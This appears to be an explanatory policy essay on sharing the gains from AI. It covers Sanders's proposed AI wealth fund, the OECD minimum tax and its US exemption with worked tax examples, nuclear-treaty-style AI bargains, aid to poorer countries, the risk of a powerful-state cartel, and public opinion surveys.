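Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and Sanders had no cosponsors when he released it. The idea that the public should own part of the AI companies has wider support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he agreed with it, though not with a public share of half. Trump has also proposed government stakes, and Cato counts 20 companies in which his administration already holds them, though others dispute that count.

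### People outside the United States

Sanders writes in the bill's findings that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and concludes that the wealth must benefit humanity. But the bill would pay only "the American people". If the fund paid the same $350 billion to all 8.3 billion people in the world, each would receive about $42 a year, which would matter a lot to someone living on less than $3 a day.

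Foreign shareholders would pay part of the levy. Norway's wealth fund, for example, owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, and the levy would halve its stake in their AI businesses.

The omission is unsurprising, since American senators answer to American voters, but Sanders's own reasoning also applies to people in other countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors build on knowledge accumulated by people all over the world. They contrast the London family that kept its obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations with Volvo, which let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. They leave open how to share AI's benefits in practice. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) likewise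 argues that the country where a company is headquartered isn't the only one with a claim on its profits, since the workers, data and minerals may come from many others.

### Taxing profits across borders

Other governments can't easily take shares in American companies, but they can try to tax those companies. This is difficult because a company can book its profits in a country with low taxes. In October 2021, 137 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries’ Tax* (2026).

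Take a company that books $10 billion of profit in a country where it pays 5%:

Tax at the 15% minimum: 15% × $10 billion = $1.5 billion

Tax already paid: 5% × $10 billion = $0.5 billion

Further tax due: $1.5 billion − $0.5 billion = $1 billion

The actual rules first exempt some profit in proportion to local wages and physical assets, and AI companies own a great deal of data centre equipment. For 2026 the allowance for assets is 7.4% of their value, so a $20 billion data centre in the low-tax country would exempt about $1.5 billion of profit and cut the further tax to roughly $850 million.

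The country where the company books the profit can collect the further tax first. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and then the other countries where the group operates. The Trump administration objected to foreign governments taxing American companies this way. Accounting Times reports that the G7 countries agreed in mid-2025 to exempt American companies, after the US threatened them with a retaliatory "revenge tax".

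On 5 January 2026 the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the negotiations, published the final deal. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, it exempts American multinationals from both rules that let other countries tax profits booked elsewhere, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) reports that the EU has confirmed it will apply the exemption. The exemption does not cancel American companies' obligations for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026).

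| Where an American company books the $10 billion | Who could collect the $1 billion under the original rules | Who can collect now |
|---|---|---|
| A low-tax country with its own 15% minimum | That country | That country |
| A low-tax country without one | Other countries where the group operates | Only the United States, under its own rules |
| The United States, after generous tax breaks | Other countries where the group operates | Only the United States, under its own rules |

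Countries can still tax what companies earn within their own borders, a right that the US Treasury acknowledged in a statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*. The United States also has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. In simplified form, the rate is 12.6%, less a credit for 90% of the foreign tax paid:

(12.6% × $10 billion) − (90% × $0.5 billion) = $0.81 billion

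So the company would still pay most of the $1 billion, but to Washington. It might pay much less, because the American rules let a company use high taxes in one country to offset low taxes in another.

Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer this arrangement to abandoning the minimum tax. But the arrangement exempts the companies that matter most for AI. A tax on profit also raises nothing from a company that makes a loss, and a minimum rate doesn't entitle a country to revenue merely because its people use a product.

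An earlier OECD plan would have done that. Countries where the largest multinationals had customers could have taxed a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. For a company with $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit, the sum is:

25% × ($40 billion − $10 billion) = $7.5 billion of profit for those countries to tax

The plan needed American ratification to take effect and never got it. According to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, governments have now asked the OECD to plan further work on the problem.

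The UN is negotiating a separate tax convention, and the United States walked out of those talks in February 2025. The Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) estimates that taxing companies where they really do business would bring governments $394 billion more a year. It also reports that the EU and Britain oppose the draft text, although they would gain the most. The network campaigns for the convention, so its estimate warrants some caution. Many tax treaties prevent a country from taxing a foreign company that has no office there. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments therefore want the convention to require countries to renegotiate those treaties.

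The United States can tax its own AI companies more without a treaty. It taxes corporations less than comparable countries do, according to Milin's *Why Doesn't the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?* A treaty becomes necessary when other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil, want a share of that tax revenue.

### The nuclear bargain

A country may accept limits on a technology if it gets something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

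Several proposals apply this idea to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering countries access to safe AI if they accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes nuclear-style institutions based on control of computing power. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international project that would develop advanced AI and share the benefits with every country that signed its treaty.

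A country can use shared civilian technology to make weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Peaceful and dangerous uses are even harder to separate in AI, because the same general-purpose model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing specialised or older models, or giving monitored access that the supplier can cut off.

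Control over access protects the supplier but leaves the recipient dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could threaten to withdraw access to get its way on another issue. A hospital system that relied on a foreign model would be an easy target. An agreement could let suppliers cut off access only for proven misuse, after notice and a hearing before an independent panel. The United States and China would have to give up some leverage to accept this.

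The bargain also suits countries without frontier models better than it suits China, which would be unlikely to stop developing its own models in exchange for access to American ones. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, such as a vote on how the most advanced systems are built and used. China would probably ask for power sharing. Even that might not be enough, since a country that reached superintelligence first might be able to break its promises with few consequences.

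### Money and training for poorer countries

Market forces will spread some of AI's benefits without any agreement. Chatbots are available in most countries, and developers publish capable models that anyone can download. But Dennis and colleagues calculated in 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, equal to 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly. Internet access is a more persistent problem, and about a third of the world's population still lacks a reliable connection.

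Rich countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money. Money is the most flexible but has the worst record. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Voluntary promises by companies are also fragile. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and intended the excess for its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

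The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for a voluntary global fund of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. That equals about three days of the yearly payout Sanders plans for Americans. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the separate AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. According to UNDP (2026), officials met in October to move it "from launch to delivery".

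Helping developing countries benefit from AI is a large part of China's AI diplomacy. In July 2024 China led a UN resolution on helping them build AI capacity, a few months after the United States led one on safe and trustworthy AI that attracted more than 120 co-sponsors, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, so they have agreed in this area, but they also compete in it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that this rivalry strongly influences who gets AI's benefits, and a recipient might have to use one side's cloud services or support it at the UN.

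In August, the World Bank told developing countries that they had only a narrow window to embrace AI (Fitzgerald, 2026, *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*). The UN's scientific panel found, however, that countries do not have to build frontier models to benefit, and that specialised systems have already produced documented gains in health and farming.

### Would a pact entrench the powerful?

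An agreement among the strongest AI powers could become a cartel. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first be the only voting members of the council that sets the limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division in 1968, and the five countries it recognised as nuclear powers still have their weapons. Strict safety rules can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford tests and lawyers that smaller companies cannot.

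The danger is greatest if AI replaces the people whose cooperation a government needs. Some soldiers, police and officials may refuse to help a president ignore an election, but software that replaced them might not. Safety testing alone would not help, because a system that obeys its owner perfectly could pass every test.

A handful of companies already lead the industry, so leaving it alone would not prevent this concentration. An agreement could reduce the concentration or increase it. To reduce it, negotiators could exempt small developers, publish the safety standards, and let other countries elect some of the council's members. At home, legislatures would need to know about secret government projects, courts would need records of how officials use the most capable models, and employees would need protection when they report abuses. Sanders's fund would take some power from billionaires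 but give a future president more influence over who votes half the shares in every large AI company.

### Rights and the risk of asking for too much

The United States, China and the EU will not agree on what rights people have against the state. American and European governments often tie AI governance to democracy, while Dennis and colleagues point out that the Chinese Communist Party prioritizes sovereignty and social stability.

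Since Chinese safety rules also cover political content, the safest course is to leave speech and political rights out of the common safety tests and let each side keep stricter rules of its own. The United States made arms control agreements with the Soviet Union without agreeing on free elections. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the two governments and 33 others put security, trade and human rights in separate parts of one political document. The Soviet Union broke many of its promises on rights, but dissidents could cite them when they criticized the government.

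Adding economic aims could endanger a safety deal, because every added subject gives someone another reason to refuse. The US Senate might accept limits on dangerous models but reject them if they came with a global tax. The world trade talks that began in Doha in 2001 tried to settle many subjects together and never produced the full agreement.

Economic benefits sometimes make an agreement possible. In 1990 richer countries created a fund to help developing ones give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China joined the ozone treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held back partly because of the cost. The fund paid directly for compliance, which is a better model than putting every worthwhile goal into one agreement. An AI safety agreement could pay for testing laboratories and secure access to AI in poorer countries, while tax and labour rules were negotiated separately,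 to succeed or fail on their own.

### What the public wants

Americans are worried about AI, especially its effect on work. In a Blue Rose Research poll that Sanders cites, 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 56% feared that they or a family member would lose a job within a year. Blue Rose works mainly for Democrats, and neither question measured support for Sanders's fund. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

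In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84% thought AI needed careful management to protect workers' privacy and ensure transparency. In other surveys, Chinese respondents tend to be more optimistic about AI than Americans.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An agreement that Washington and Beijing wrote alone would therefore start with less public trust than one that included Europe. None of these surveys measured whether people would give up growth, pay more tax or let foreign inspectors into their country's data centres to get the protection they want.
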